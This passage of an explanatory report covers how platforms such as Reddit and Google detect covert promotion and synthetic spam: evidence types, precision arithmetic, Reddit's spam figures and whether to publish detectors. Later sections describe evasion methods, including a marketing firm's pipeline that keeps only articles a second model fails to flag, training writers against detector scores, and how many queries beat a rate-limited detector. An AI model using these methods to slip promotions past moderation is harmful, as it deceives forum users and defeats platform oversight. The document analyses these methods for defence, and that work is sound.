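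Vijeh's *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?* shows that even a long posting history may reveal little about whether an account is astroturfing (faking grassroots support). The study covers 51,129 comments from six Reddit forums about knives. In threads where people asked what to buy, the 5% of accounts that mentioned brands most heavily wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions, compared with 7.9% expected by chance. For one brand, the figures were 31% and 8%. Yet these accounts were about 4.5 years old and had posted in 66 forums, much like a comparison group. They could belong to paid promoters or to people who really like one knife maker. Vijeh withheld the usernames, so nobody else can check the comparison of histories, but promoters and fans would be hard to tell apart even with better data.

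### Evidence from outside the text

A platform has other evidence, and each kind has its own costs.

| Evidence | What it can show | Cost to privacy | Who might be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account history | Someone keeps returning to one brand | The platform profiles years of a person's posts | Loyal customers |
| Coordination | Several accounts act together | The platform compares devices, connections and timing across users | Households, offices, fans who react to the same news |
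| Payment records | A seller paid the author | Someone inspects private financial data | People the seller paid for unrelated work |
| Disclosure | The author admits a connection | A pseudonymous user may have to name an employer | People who misunderstood the rule |

Payment records come closest to proving a hidden interest, but sellers and marketing agencies hold them, and a forum usually can't demand them. The records also miss unpaid connections, such as when a reviewer is the restaurant owner's brother. They are better suited to investigating a particular seller than to screening every user. Price movements may show that a post about a cryptocurrency had influence, but not that its author owned the coin.

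Disclosure rules give honest sponsors a way to comply and provide correctly labelled sales language for the detector, though they won't make a determined shill confess. They also let moderators act against an undisclosed connection once they can prove it, without having to decide whether the praise was sincere.

Combining evidence can raise precision greatly. Suppose a text detector flags 900 shill posts and 1,980 honest ones, and a coordination check then picks out 60% of those shill posts and 5% of the honest ones. That leaves 540 shill posts and 99 honest posts, so precision is 85%, although overall recall falls to 54%. The gain is smaller if the honest posters whom the text detector flags are also the ones most likely to look coordinated. If the check picked out 20% of their posts, precision would be only 58%. The shills who escape detection would mostly be those who work alone.

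### Reddit's figures

Reddit announced improvements to its spam detection on July 6, 2026. The company told users that it examines signals as soon as someone creates an account. Bloomberg also quotes the company as saying it uses language models to catch "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behaviour and artificial hype".

Reddit said the improved systems caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter and cut users' exposure to spam by 20% from a year earlier. It also reported blocking 23 million views of spam a day and revoking as many as 2 million votes, according to Open Magazine's *Algorithm against Algorithm*. The company attributed the rise in detected spam mainly to better tools and said spam itself had not increased much.

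These figures show that the system is busy, but none of them is a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. They also cover all spam, and shill posts may be a small part of it. The exposure figure presumably counts only spam that Reddit eventually recognized, so a shill post that was never detected would not raise it.

By Reddit's count, volunteer moderators made more than 52% of post and comment removals in the second half of 2025. This protection disappears if the promoter is the moderator. Shanzila Ahmed, the marketer whose posts ChatGPT had cited, told Bloomberg that some clients had benefited from moderating forums they created. She said that when Reddit removed some of her agency's posts, the agency kept publishing new ones. Because a campaign like that can replace removed posts, moderators need to act on the account or the seller as well as the post.

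Reddit had also announced measures against bots in March. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) lists a label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways, better tools for reporting bots, and human verification for accounts that behave suspiciously. Verification can show that a person runs an account, but a customer who is paid to post would pass.

### Google's clusters

In *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, Mathur, Liu and colleagues at Google describe a system they built to detect synthetic video spam. It relies much more on links between accounts and has two classifiers. The first uses Google's private data on infrastructure and behaviour to find clusters of accounts that one operator probably controls. The second judges their content. One model condenses the video, audio, transcript and upload schedule into a text summary,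 and a fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash then rates the channel.

Very high scores trigger automatic enforcement, clearly harmless channels get automatic approval, and people review the rest. Automatic findings of a violation had a precision of 95% both for videos of stories read by a synthetic voice and for synthetic sexual content, but recall was 83% for the first and 68% for the second. The researchers accepted more misses to avoid punishing legitimate creators who use AI. Automatic approval was less reliable in one category, shock and gore, where 28% of approvals were wrong (a precision of 72%).

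Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report in a summary of the same work that the system terminated 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels in six months. That averages 2.6 channels per cluster, so the system apparently doesn't need large groups. The summary describes the system as deployed, while the full paper says Google designed and evaluated it for video platforms, so its exact status is unclear.

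According to the full paper, fewer than 1% of decisions were overturned. This figure may leave out wrongly terminated creators who never appealed, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. Even an error rate of 1% would mean that 1,300 of 130,000 channels were wrongly terminated.

Requiring a cluster protects individuals who experiment with AI. Applied to shilling, the same requirement could protect a lone enthusiast, but it would also miss a single paid customer with one account. *The Synthetic Gap*, another Google project, uses separate AI agents to examine the cluster, the behaviour and the content, and a fourth agent to combine their findings. A forum could use the same arrangement, but few forums have Google's data on who controls which accounts.

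### The same tools in a promoter's hands

Anyone with access to a detector's scores can use them to select less detectable promotions or to train a model to write them, as the teams at Touché did. Commercial promoters already do something similar. DEJAN, a search-marketing firm, describes an automated pipeline in which one model writes articles containing a client's link and a second model tries to identify the paid link. The firm keeps an article only if the link is intact and the second model fails to spot it.

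DEJAN's method repeats the contest between generator and detector and adds a payload check, but here the generator's output is the product. The writing model even receives the evaluator's grading rules. DEJAN's account shows that the method is in commercial use, but not how well the articles evade anyone else's detector. Passing a private evaluator may be weak evidence that they do, as TeamCMU's far lower miss rate against the hidden classifier suggests.

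One argument for publishing detectors is that outside researchers can train new attackers against them and find weaknesses the builders missed. Users who believe a flag was wrong can also examine how it came about. Small forums that could never train a detector can use a published one, and moderators like those at r/Biohackers have few alternatives. Keeping a detector secret may also protect it less than it seems to, since an attacker can train a surrogate on public data.

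Attackers can query a published detector for free, without limit, and have access to its weights. They can test every draft in private, so the platform sees only the drafts that pass. They can also adapt their posts to the detector, because it stays the same until its builders release a new version. A forum that depends on a downloaded copy may be slow to update it.

Builders could publish only part of a detector. They could release the method, the error rates and older versions, let vetted researchers attack the current version, and keep its weights and live scores private. That would preserve most of the scrutiny of full publication and deny attackers an exact copy to practise on. Small forums couldn't use the current detector unless someone hosted it for them, with limits on its use.

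### Hidden scores and limited queries

Hiding the detector's score forces an attacker to work from yes-or-no answers, which slows the search but doesn't stop it. If each draft independently has a 90% chance of being flagged, an attacker with five queries has a 41% chance of finding one that passes. With 20 queries, the chance is 88%. A limit of five queries per account therefore does little against someone with ten accounts. Five queries per text were enough to fool most of the detectors that Sadasivan and colleagues tested, although they used older models and the detectors only had to recognize machine writing.

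A platform can't completely hide its detector's verdicts, because a promoter can see which posts disappear. Delaying and batching removals would make it harder for the promoter to tell what got a post flagged, but the posts would stay up longer, perhaps long enough for a chatbot to cite them.

Reddit has had trouble with hidden feedback before, when it used secret rules to alter displayed vote counts so that manipulators couldn't see the exact effect of their votes. The Verge Today's *Reddit upvote downvote scoring system recalculation* (2016) reports that the company dropped some of these rules because they could artificially lower scores and make honest posts look as if crowds had voted against them. This undermined users' trust in the scores.

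Telling users why a post was removed helps honest users appeal, but it also helps promoters revise their posts to avoid detection. A platform can compromise by sending a brief, standard notice first and having a person give the detailed reason during an appeal. Honest users can still get an explanation, while promoters have to appeal each draft separately to get feedback on it.
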